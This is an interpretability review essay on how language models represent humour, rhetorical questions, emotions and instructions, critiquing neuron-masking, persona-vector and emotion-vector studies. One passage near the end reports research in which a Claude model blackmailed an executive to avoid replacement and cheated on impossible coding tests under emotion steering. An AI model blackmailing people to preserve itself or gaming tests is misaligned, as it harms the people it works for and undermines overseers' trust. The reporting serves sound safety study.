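The texts on a latent's page come from a fixed collection, which may contain few good jokes. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write suitable texts instead. The model is a copy of the one under study, Qwen3.6-27B. It receives a direction v and produces a text x, and training rewards it according to

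s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation at token t. The reward is high if the activation at some token points in nearly the same direction as v. No person or language model has to judge the text, because running it through the original model shows whether the latent fires.

They tested the method on 512 SAE latents not used in training. For 89% of the latents, at least one of eight generated texts activated the latent, and for about 30%, a generated text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens. For 6.5%, all 64 attempts failed. The failures were concentrated among rare latents and those that depend on position, such as latents for lists and tables. A latent that fires only at the end of a joke might well be hard to activate too.

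The generated texts were also less varied than ordinary ones, and the labels a language model wrote from them were accurate but too narrow. These labels identified only 38% of the passages on which the latents fired, compared with 71% for labels based on ordinary text, though they were better at rejecting passages on which the latents didn't fire.

A model trained in this way for Llama 3.1 could write texts for latent 22043. If it wrote jokes that never mention humour, and the latent fired on them in Llama, that would be better evidence than any list of promoted words. If it wrote only reviews of comedies, the latent might still respond to jokes, because the training rewards only the text that best matches the direction, not coverage of weaker matches.

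## Humour neurons in Llama 3.1

Researchers can also look for humour directly in a model's neurons, without relying on a dictionary and its labels. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the feed-forward layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for neurons that respond selectively to one of six emotions or one of four rhetorical devices: humour, sarcasm, metaphor and hyperbole. They conclude that such neurons exist and that the model relies on them. For humour, however, switching the neurons off made the model more accurate, and accuracy fell only under a method they had tuned to lower it.

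### Selection by entropy

Zheng and colleagues gave the model texts for each device and counted the tokens on which each neuron fired. Dividing by the total number of tokens gives P_k, the neuron's firing probability for device k. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ_k P_k ln P_k

and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest values. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so a neuron that fires almost only on humour should have a low one. But this holds only if the probabilities add up to 1, and a neuron's four firing probabilities generally don't. The table compares the printed formula with a version that first divides each probability by the sum of all four.

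| Invented neuron | H as printed | H after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on 0.1% of tokens for every device | 0.028 | 1.39 |
| Fires on 50% of tokens for humour and 1% for the others | 0.485 | 0.28 |
| Fires on 99.9% of tokens for every device | 0.004 | 1.39 |

Without rescaling, the humour neuron ranks last, behind a neuron that almost never fires and one that almost always does, because −P ln P is close to zero when P is near 0 or 1. Rescaling reverses the order and gives the two unselective neurons the highest possible score, ln 4.

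Zheng and colleagues don't make clear which version they used. They call the division by the number of tokens "normalization" and describe no rescaling step before the entropy calculation. *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same procedure on the same model and gives the rescaling as a separate equation. Zheng and colleagues may also have rescaled without describing it, but they don't link to any code that would show whether they did.

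Rescaling alone has the opposite weakness, because it gives the best possible score, zero, to a neuron that fires on a single humour token and on nothing else. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), which introduced the method to find neurons for particular languages, therefore also excludes neurons that hardly ever fire. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B on its own texts, this means a neuron must fire on more than 55.4% of tokens for at least one language. That threshold would exclude the nearly silent neuron in the table and, narrowly, the humour neuron. Neither group of emotion researchers describes such a threshold.

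Even with the correct formula, the selection compares humour only with the other three devices, not with serious text. A neuron that fires equally often on jokes and on recipes could qualify if it rarely fires on the other three collections. Each device also comes from its own dataset, with *ColBERT* supplying the humour, so a neuron that responds to the style of Reddit posts could be mistaken for a humour neuron. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having one language model write dialogues for all six emotions on the same 5,040 topics. Someone could do the same for rhetorical devices, although that model's habits might then make the jokes recognisable.

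It is also somewhat unclear what counts as firing. Zheng and colleagues describe a neuron as a single number with negative values set to zero. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) explains that the feed-forward layer in Llama 3 multiplies two numbers for each neuron, and that the neuron usually counts as active if the first is positive. The second can still be negative, so an active neuron can have a negative output. The averages used in the masking experiments would depend on which of these numbers the researchers recorded.

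### Neurons in the top layers

The neurons for all four devices cluster near the output. Activation stays low through the first 25 of the model's 32 layers, then rises sharply and peaks at the top. Zheng and colleagues infer that the model processes rhetoric by integrating meaning in its top layers.

Zheng's group found the same pattern for emotions, but Lee and colleagues found that emotion neurons in this model peak in the middle layers and become less common later, with a slight rise near the end. The difference might come from rescaling or from the texts, since Zheng's group used an existing collection of everyday dialogues. The location of these neurons seems to depend heavily on how researchers select them, so the result for humour needs repeating before we can conclude much from it about the model.

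Zheng and colleagues also masked neurons in the bottom, middle and top layers separately. Masking the top layers lowered accuracy more than masking the middle or bottom, and masking all layers lowered it most. But the top layers contain more of the selected neurons, so this comparison doesn't separate a layer's importance from the number of neurons masked. A fairer test would mask the same number in each group of layers.

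### Three ways to mask a neuron

The main test measures how accurately the model recognises each device when the neurons selected for it are masked by one of three methods. Zeroing sets every selected neuron to zero. Mean substitution replaces each one with the average value of the unselected neurons in its layer. Adaptive masking, which Zheng and colleagues introduced, weakens neurons without switching them off.

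Adaptive masking begins with a new selection. For each neuron i, the researchers compute

D_i = |A_i,target − A_i,other| / A_i,all

where the three values of A are the neuron's average activation on texts with the device, texts without it and all texts. A neuron that averages 3 on jokes, 1 on serious texts and 2 overall has a D of 1. They take the 10% of neurons with the highest D and multiply each activation by

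1 − α A_i / A_i^max

Here α sets the strength of the reduction, and the fraction is presumably the neuron's activation relative to its maximum. If α is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.4, the neuron keeps 80% of its activation. The researchers then measure accuracy on development data, a set of texts reserved for tuning. If accuracy hasn't fallen, they raise α and the selection threshold and try again.

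The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first on test texts from the original dataset and then on a second dataset. For humour, the second dataset is FunLines, a collection of news headlines that people edited to make them funny.

| Device | Zeroing | Mean | Adaptive | Zeroing, second dataset | Mean, second dataset | Adaptive, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | +10.67 | +7.23 | −4.28 | +9.31 | +7.58 | −5.96 |
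| Sarcasm | −4.17 | −5.78 | −10.61 | −3.95 | −5.73 | −11.63 |
| Metaphor | +3.37 | +5.62 | −7.29 | +5.64 | +6.14 | −6.79 |
| Hyperbole | +4.49 | +2.25 | −13.48 | +5.28 | +3.71 | −14.27 |

Among all ten categories, including the six emotions, humour has the largest rises in accuracy under zeroing and mean substitution and the smallest falls under adaptive masking, on both datasets. Humour is therefore the category where the masking results least support the claim that the selected neurons help the model. Sarcasm is the only device for which all three methods lower accuracy.

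The researchers give no margins of error for these changes. All three changes for hyperbole on the original dataset are whole multiples of 1/89, so that test set may have contained as few as 89 texts. If the humour test set was of similar size, a fall of 4.28 points would be about four texts.

### Why accuracy might rise

Zheng and colleagues suggest that when they switch off the humour neurons, other neurons compensate. Lee's group offers the same explanation for emotions whose neurons could be masked without harm. Compensation explains unchanged accuracy well, since several neurons may carry the same information, but it is a poor explanation for a rise of more than ten points. If the remaining neurons recognise humour better than the full set does, the masked neurons must have been interfering with recognition.

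The neurons' position makes compensation even less likely. Only later layers can respond to a change in a neuron, because neurons in the same layer work in parallel. There are four layers after layer 28 and none after the last layer.

Mean substitution removes all of a humour neuron's own response, although the researchers say that some of the neurons' information remains. Their formula gives every masked neuron in a layer the same value, the average of the layer's other neurons. If that average is 1, a humour neuron becomes 1 whether it was at 0 or at 5. The substitution also switches on neurons that had been silent, which makes it an odd way to remove a signal.

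A simpler possibility is that masking changes how readily the model answers "humorous". For example, if the test has 100 jokes and 100 serious texts, and the model labels 50 of the jokes and 2 of the serious texts humorous, its accuracy is (50 + 98)/200, or 74%. If masking makes it answer "humorous" more readily, so that it gives that label to 80 jokes and 12 serious texts, accuracy rises to (80 + 88)/200, or 84%, even though the model mislabels six times as many serious texts. The effect is even stronger if accuracy is measured only on texts that have the device, as Lee's group measured it for each emotion, because a model that always answers "humorous" would score 100%. Reporting accuracy separately for jokes and serious texts would show whether this happened.

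The researchers may also have selected the wrong neurons. If they used the entropy formula as printed, the lowest 1% would be mainly neurons that fire almost never or almost always. Zeroing a neuron that almost never fires should change little, so the large effects suggest that at least some of the selected neurons were active. Neurons that almost always fire could explain these effects, since removing many of them would disturb the model in general and could easily shift its answers.

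The emotion results make a problem with the neuron selection more plausible. When Lee and colleagues masked their disgust neurons in the same model, accuracy on disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%, whereas it rose by 3.47 points when Zheng's group zeroed theirs. Simple masking can evidently lower accuracy a lot if the neurons are the right ones for the test. But rescaling can't be the whole answer, because Lee's group also found that masking anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger.

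### What adaptive masking tests

Adaptive masking lowers accuracy in all ten categories, which Zheng and colleagues take as evidence that the model uses the humour neurons they had identified. But they identified those neurons as the lowest 1% by entropy, while adaptive masking selects the top 10% by D. They don't report how much the two sets overlap, so adaptive masking could lower accuracy even if the original humour neurons did nothing.

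The new set isn't limited to humour neurons either, because D uses the absolute difference. A neuron that averages 1 on jokes and 3 on serious texts gets the same score as one with the averages reversed. The researchers describe the set as active only on the target texts, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

The tuning also makes a fall on the development data almost inevitable. If it were applied to a random 10% of neurons, a weak mask might leave accuracy at 80%, a stronger one might raise it to 81%, and an even stronger one might damage the model enough to lower it to 75%, where the tuning would stop. The random neurons would then appear to be important for humour. The paper reports no comparison with random neurons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 4.28-point fall is due to humour.

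The researchers tuned the mask only on the development data and used each test set once, so the falls in accuracy on new texts aren't an accident of the texts used for tuning. The result on FunLines is more informative because it involves a different kind of humour. FunLines consists entirely of headlines, and accuracy fell slightly more there than on the original test set. Weakening the masked neurons should have mattered little on FunLines if they only separated Reddit posts from newspaper headlines. This is modest evidence that the mask affects something the two tasks share, which could be recognising humour, following the question or choosing between answers.

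The rises under zeroing and mean substitution also appear on FunLines, which makes them hard to dismiss as noise. These neurons seem to have a fairly consistent effect on the model's answers about humour, but not the effect one would expect from neurons that help to detect it.

Separating these explanations would require using the same procedure to mask a random set of neurons with the same size, layers and average activation. It would also require testing whether masking humour neurons leaves performance on sarcasm, metaphor and hyperbole intact. Lee's group ran a similar test for six emotions, masking each emotion's neurons and measuring accuracy on all six. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman compared four kinds of rule for selecting neurons across three models that process speech. Such a comparison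 would be especially useful for humour, where the entropy rule and D may select quite different neurons.

### Making a serious sentence count as humorous

Zheng and colleagues also tried the reverse of masking. While the model read a text without the device, they changed each selected neuron to

n_new = n + βn̄

where n̄ is the neuron's average on texts with the device and β sets the strength. A neuron at 1 with an average of 4 on jokes would rise to 3 if β is 0.5. They then measured the share of texts that the model assigned to the device, and for every device that share went up.

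This shows that the neurons can change the model's answer, but not that they make the model represent a sentence as funny. The added activity may just make the word "humor" a more likely answer, as SAIF's last-layer latents did with "French". This is a serious possibility because most of the selected neurons lie in the top layers. Asking the model whether a serious sentence is serious would help to test this, since it should answer "no" if it now represents the sentence as a joke. Changing the wording of the possible answers should remove the effect if the neurons only promote a word.

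The steering result is also hard to reconcile with the zeroing result. If zeroing raised accuracy by making the model more likely to answer "humorous", then adding activity and removing it both had the same effect. The experiments may have used different sets of neurons, which would resolve the conflict. If they didn't, the results would suggest that almost any large disturbance makes that answer more likely, and disturbing random neurons would again be the obvious control.

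The researchers also added the activity of rhetoric neurons while the model identified emotions. Adding the activity of humour neurons made the model worse at recognising happiness and surprise but better at recognising some other emotions, including anger and fear. The researchers suggest that a playful tone dilutes happiness and surprise. This result is odd if the neurons represent humour, which should go with happiness more than with fear. The gains and losses could instead come from a shift in which answers the model prefers. If it answers "anger" more often and "happiness" less often, its accuracy rises on angry texts and falls on happy ones, even if it is no better at recognising emotions.

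The formula for this experiment is also narrower than the description suggests. The researchers give it for metaphor and presumably used it for the other devices. They record the average activation of each rhetoric neuron, but add it only to the emotion neuron with the same index, which is the same neuron. If neurons 3, 8 and 12 are for fear and neurons 8 and 20 are for humour, only neuron 8 has a recorded value to add. The experiment would then strengthen the neurons that belong to both sets, rather than pass a humour signal to the emotion neurons.

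### Steering towards a humorous style

None of these experiments made the model write anything funny. The best evidence that a model can be made to do so comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 as directions for traits such as sycophancy. A persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations when it answers questions under an instruction to show a trait and when it answers the same questions under an instruction to avoid it.

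Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built such vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The traits included 19 general ones, such as humorous, sarcastic and hyperbolic. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait natural if its average score was at least 70 without steering and rose by at most 10 points with it. They called a trait steerable if its average started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, for example from 20 to 45.

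In Qwen3 8B, 16 of the general traits were steerable and the other three were natural, so either the vector could strengthen humour or the model already showed it by default. The average gain for general traits was 21 points in Qwen3 8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b, where four of them resisted steering. Zeng and colleagues report one of the largest gains for hyperbole and list it with sarcasm among the styles that remain steerable in both models, but they don't single out humour. They checked their judge against another model only for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, so its ratings of humour are less certain.

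Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied humour more closely, as one of four traits in OLMo 3 7B. They extracted vectors at 17 points in the model's initial training, keeping only coherent answers that showed the trait. To steer, they used

z_new = z + cμv/‖v‖

where v is the persona vector, μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c is the strength. Scaling by μ means that c = 0.1 always adds a tenth of the usual activation length, which makes different stages of training comparable. They measured the change in the judge's rating over ten continuations of each of 20 neutral prompts.

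The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of training, while the vector for humour still had little effect by the end of pretraining. Its effect grew after supervised fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour requires an understanding of language in context that the base model is still acquiring. They also note that fine-tuning may have made the vector easier to extract, since their method requires a model that can write in the desired style. A base model might recognise jokes well before it can produce them, and this method would not detect that.

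This study has better controls than the neuron experiments, including random and shuffled controls for the steering effect, and its judge's ratings agreed closely with those of people. But the vector is best understood as a direction for an output style, because the study defines the trait as a preference for playful or comedic phrasing, and a text can be playful without containing a joke. Like any difference of means, the vector will also include whatever else tends to accompany humour, such as informal words and exclamation marks.

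Whether the same direction also responds to jokes the model reads is an open question that is easy to test. A researcher could extract a humour vector from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measure activations along it for the funny and serious headlines from Unfun.me. They could also compare the vector with the directions that Zheng's humour neurons add to the residual stream. If those neurons represent humour in general, strengthening them should also make the model's own answers funnier.

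## Rhetorical questions, emotions and other concepts that name no thing

The direction that makes a model write playfully may not be the one that responds when the model reads a joke. A concept like humour could have one direction in a model, several, or a different one in each kind of text. The humour and summarisation studies don't settle which is true, but researchers have measured this more carefully for rhetorical questions, emotions and pairs of opposed traits.

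### Rhetorical questions on Twitter and Reddit

Like jokes, rhetorical questions aren't marked by a fixed word. "Who would ever agree with this?" can be a criticism or a genuine request for names. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell the two uses apart in two labelled collections. One has 4,997 questions from Twitter, 47% of them rhetorical, each with the preceding tweet. The other has 971 questions from Reddit, 63% of them rhetorical, each in its paragraph. Both kinds of question in each collection come from the same website, so the probes can't succeed by recognising the source, as joke classifiers often do.

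The main tests used the activation at the last token in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, reduced to the 64 directions along which the activations vary most. For each collection, the researchers computed a difference of means and trained two linear probes with different loss functions. In the deeper layers, the difference of means reached an AUROC of about 0.8. The trained probes reached 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Directions from one collection still scored 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, so the two collections must share something.

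Yao and colleagues then checked whether different directions rank the same questions highest. Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Overlap is the number of questions in both top fifths divided by the number in at least one. Two random fifths would have an overlap of about 0.11.

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap, top fifth | Overlap, bottom fifth |
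|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe and difference of means, same collection | about 0.5–0.7 | 0.6–0.8 | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Same method, different collections | 0.2–0.4 | often 0.5 or lower in deep layers | often below 0.2 | 0.3–0.4 |

An overlap of 0.2 means the two top fifths share only a third of their questions. The researchers conclude that models represent rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues.

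### How two accurate probes can disagree

Suppose a model has one cue for questions that advance an argument and another for a tone of disbelief, and each of two probes detects only one of them.

| Invented text | Label | Argument probe | Disbelief probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay that asks "Why not?" and answers itself | rhetorical | 6 | 3 |
| An essay that asks "So what?" and moves on | rhetorical | 5 | 2 |
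| "You paid money for that?" | rhetorical | 3 | 5 |
| "You call that a mountain?" | rhetorical | 2 | 6 |
| "Which bus goes to the airport?" | informational | 1 | 1 |
| "What time is it?" | informational | 0 | 0 |

Both probes score every rhetorical question above every informational one, so both have an AUROC of 1. Yet their directions are perpendicular, they share neither of their top two texts, and their rank correlation is only 0.49. Their bottom two texts are the same because informational questions lack both cues, which would explain why the real probes agreed more at the bottom of their rankings. A probe that added the two scores would also classify perfectly, so an accurate probe doesn't show that the model has a single feature.

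The real rankings give some support to this account. When Yao and colleagues ranked the Reddit questions by the Reddit direction, the top text was a long argument about human self-importance that includes the question "Who but us cares?" The top text under the Twitter direction, ranked 230th under the Reddit direction, was legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking. A set of genuine questions about visitation rights ranked second under the Twitter direction.

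They infer that the Reddit direction responds to extended argument and the Twitter direction to short, self-contained phrasing. They also cite the average length of the top 1% of texts, which was 189 tokens under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction. But the average Reddit paragraph has 58.5 tokens, so both directions respond most strongly to unusually long texts. The top 1% also contains at most ten texts.

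Some of the disagreement may be noise. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built directions from different numbers of invented stories. With eight stories on each side, a direction classified new stories well (AUROC 0.81 to 0.93), but two directions built from separate sets of eight had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 on each side, the similarity rose above 0.9. The Reddit training set has 384 questions, but the activation at one token of a social-media post is presumably much noisier than an average over a whole story. Comparing directions built from two random halves of the Reddit set would show how much they differ when the kind of text stays the same.

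Yao and colleagues also steered Qwen3-32B with difference-of-means directions while it wrote a follow-up question to a tweet. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (informational) to 10 (rhetorical), and strong steering in several layers raised the average to about 7. Steering with the Twitter and Reddit directions separately would be a good test of whether they represent different things. The Reddit direction should produce questions that open an argument, and the Twitter direction short expressions of disbelief.

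If humour works the same way, a direction computed from dad jokes should still help to separate satirical headlines from serious ones, but it should rank different headlines as funniest than a direction computed from headlines does. This is untested. The fine-tuned classifiers of Turgeman and colleagues transferred only partly between kinds of humour, which fits the prediction, but that study compared accuracy, not directions. Directions computed from "Summarise this" and from "I don't have time to read all this" might likewise both detect requests for a summary but rank different requests highest. SAIF found that a direction from one wording hardly worked on others, which also fits, but nobody has compared the rankings.

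### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In a conversation, a model may need to distinguish the user's amusement from the tone of its own reply. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 171 emotion words that include "amused" and "playful". For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, under instructions never to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and computed

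v_e = mean_e − mean_all

where mean_e is the average over stories for emotion e and mean_all is the average over all emotions. They then removed from each vector the directions that account for half of the variance in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg increased the "terrified" vector's activation in the later layers, although the cheerful wording stayed the same. Scherbakov and colleagues found a similar pattern in three smaller models: activation of some of their own vectors rose with the dose of three drugs but not with the number of steps a user had walked. They showed only the two vectors per model, out of 1,036, that best fitted this pattern, so the replication is weaker than it may seem.

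Sofroniew and colleagues tested whose emotion the vectors follow by writing eight messages that call for a reply in a different tone. In one, a user mentions sharp chest pains but isn't worried about them. The emotion values at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those at the colon just before the reply. The values at the colon predicted the emotions in the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than the values at the end of the message did (0.59). The vectors therefore seem to follow the emotion that matters for the next few words, not a character's lasting mood.

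The researchers also looked for a direction that does represent a lasting mood. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their feelings. It chose among 15 emotions and was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for random guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues, which tests on similar dialogues could not detect.

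They did find two directions for each emotion in dialogues where the two speakers' emotions varied independently. The first represented the emotion of whoever was speaking, and the second represented the other person's. The two were nearly perpendicular. Each was almost the same whether the speaker was the user or the assistant, and stayed similar when other characters replaced them. If a user is amused, the model would represent the user's amusement along the first direction during the user's message and along the second during its own reply.

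If the same holds for humour, a model would have separate directions for a joke the current speaker is making and one the other speaker made. The joke latent in Gemma 2 2B fires mostly on the markers between messages, where Claude's emotion vectors already reflect the coming reply, so it would more likely represent a playful reply than the user's joke. This is untested. Treating the "amused" vector as a humour feature would be a mistake, because a deadpan joke need not involve an amused character, and a character can be amused by something the reader doesn't find funny.

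If the same holds for instructions, a summarisation feature should be strongest where the model is about to act on a request for a summary, and weaker where a story merely mentions that a teacher asked a pupil for one. This prediction is also untested.

### Steering with emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead is chosen about 77% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences without steering.

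Steering also changed more complex behaviour. In one fictional scenario, the model is a company's email assistant and learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the usual activation length raised the rate to 72%. Subtracting that vector, or adding "calm", lowered the rate to zero. Adding either "happy" or "sad" also lowered it, so a general shift towards pleasant or unpleasant emotions can't explain the results.

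On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at 10% strength and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one example of steered cheating, the model's text showed no sign of desperation, so the vector does more than promote words like "desperate" and "urgent".

The most specific result on playfulness is that the "playful" vector was less active in the finished model than in the base model, measured at the colon before the reply. The "brooding" and "reflective" vectors were more active. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that a humour vector had more effect on OLMo 3 after fine-tuning. Both findings can be true because a vector can become less active in normal use and still have a larger effect when someone adds it to the model's activations.

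### Opposed traits in invented stories

Scherbakov and colleagues object that subtracting the average of all emotions makes each emotion's vector depend on which emotions are on the list. Suppose an activation has one number for pleasantness and one for intensity, with calm at (1, −1), joy at (1, 1), and fear and anger both at (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0.5), so the calm vector is (1, −1.5). If contentment at (1, −1) replaces fear and anger on the list, the average becomes (1, −0.33) and the calm vector becomes (0, −0.67), which no longer includes pleasantness, although the calm stories haven't changed.

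They instead give each concept a named opposite. Calm minus fear is (2, −2) whatever else is on the list, though it still mixes pleasantness with intensity. They defined 1,036 such pairs in a sentence or two each, and two language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side in five languages and ten genres. Each story has a counterpart on the other side with the same characters and situation. As in the emotion study, the researchers averaged the activations after the first 50 tokens, then subtracted one side's average from the other's.

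These directions vary much less with the kind of text than those for rhetorical questions. A direction computed from one language had a median cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the direction computed from the other four, compared with about 0.92 for genres and 0.87 for the two models that wrote the stories. One direction therefore comes close to covering all the invented stories. But the same procedure produced every story, and changing the writer had the largest effect, so human writing could shift the directions further. When real chats and web pages were ranked by each direction, a judge model accepted a passage as an example in only about half of the top candidates.

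Vocabulary alone could also separate the stories. For the median pair, a classifier based only on words and two-word phrases reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the English stories. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. To test whether the directions depend on such words, Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing". In eight of ten pairs, the new direction had a similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, so the original didn't depend on a handful of words. But hundreds of weaker verbal clues would have remained in the stories.

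They steered Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 1,035 of the pairs, in both directions, on 24 neutral prompts per pair. At the best settings, the models' average scores were 1.24, 1.27 and 1.18 out of 2, where each score combined concept, relevance and fluency as in *AxBench*. The scores don't measure improvement over unsteered answers, which could also express a trait because the prompts were about the pair's theme. The same model wrote the prompts and judged the answers. At the highest strength, 47% of Qwen's answers steered towards the second trait in a pair were heavily repetitive, compared with 2% of Gemma's.

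### Humour and gravity

The collection has three pairs for styles of humour, but the main scores average all pairs together. Two published examples are not encouraging. In one, Llama wrote a message to a friend who is moving away. Steering towards gravity produced a formal letter of best wishes, while steering towards humour produced a friendly note that begins "Hey, I know you're leaving, but you're not going far" and contains no obvious joke. The unsteered message was already informal, so the pair may represent formality as much as humour.

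The other example used a direction for playful humour. Llama had to tell a story about a moment when humour mattered in a conversation, and the steered version describes the moment as "full of laughter, joy, and a little bit of silliness". The text is about humour, but nothing in it is funny. Two examples can't show how the direction usually works, but they show why researchers should test it by asking people whether the output is funny.

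Much of a humour direction's effect may also come from related traits. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the direction for warmth against coldness had a similarity of 0.94 with the one for empathy against indifference. For the median pair, about two-thirds of the squared length lay along six directions shared by the whole collection, the largest of which separates pleasant from unpleasant traits. One could test this for humour by removing these six components from its direction and steering with what is left, but nobody has reported doing so. If the model still made jokes, the direction would contain something specific to humour. If it only became less cheerful, most of the effect would have come from the shared part.

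### What a direction is compared with

The choice of comparison matters just as much for instructions. Suppose that any request adds (1, 0, 0) to the activation, a request to summarise also adds (0, 1, 0), and a request to translate also adds (0, 0, 1). Subtracting prompts with no instruction from summarisation prompts, as SAIF's comparison does in effect, gives (1, 1, 0). Subtracting translation prompts instead gives (0, 1, −1). These two "summarisation directions" have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, even though the model represents summarisation in only one way.

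The same effect could explain part of the gap between the Twitter and Reddit directions, because the informational questions also differ between the two websites. So low similarity between two directions is not enough to show that a model has two representations of a concept.

Instruction directions may also vary more with the prompt's format than emotional directions do. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in several formats, such as a user's message or an assistant's reply, and directions for how to produce an answer changed most. In Qwen3-8B, agreement between formats was 0.933 for verbosity against terseness and 0.982 for comforting against tormenting, a small difference. Not every stylistic contrast is sensitive to format, since formality against casualness also scored 0.982. A direction for summarising might behave like verbosity or like formality, but this is untested.
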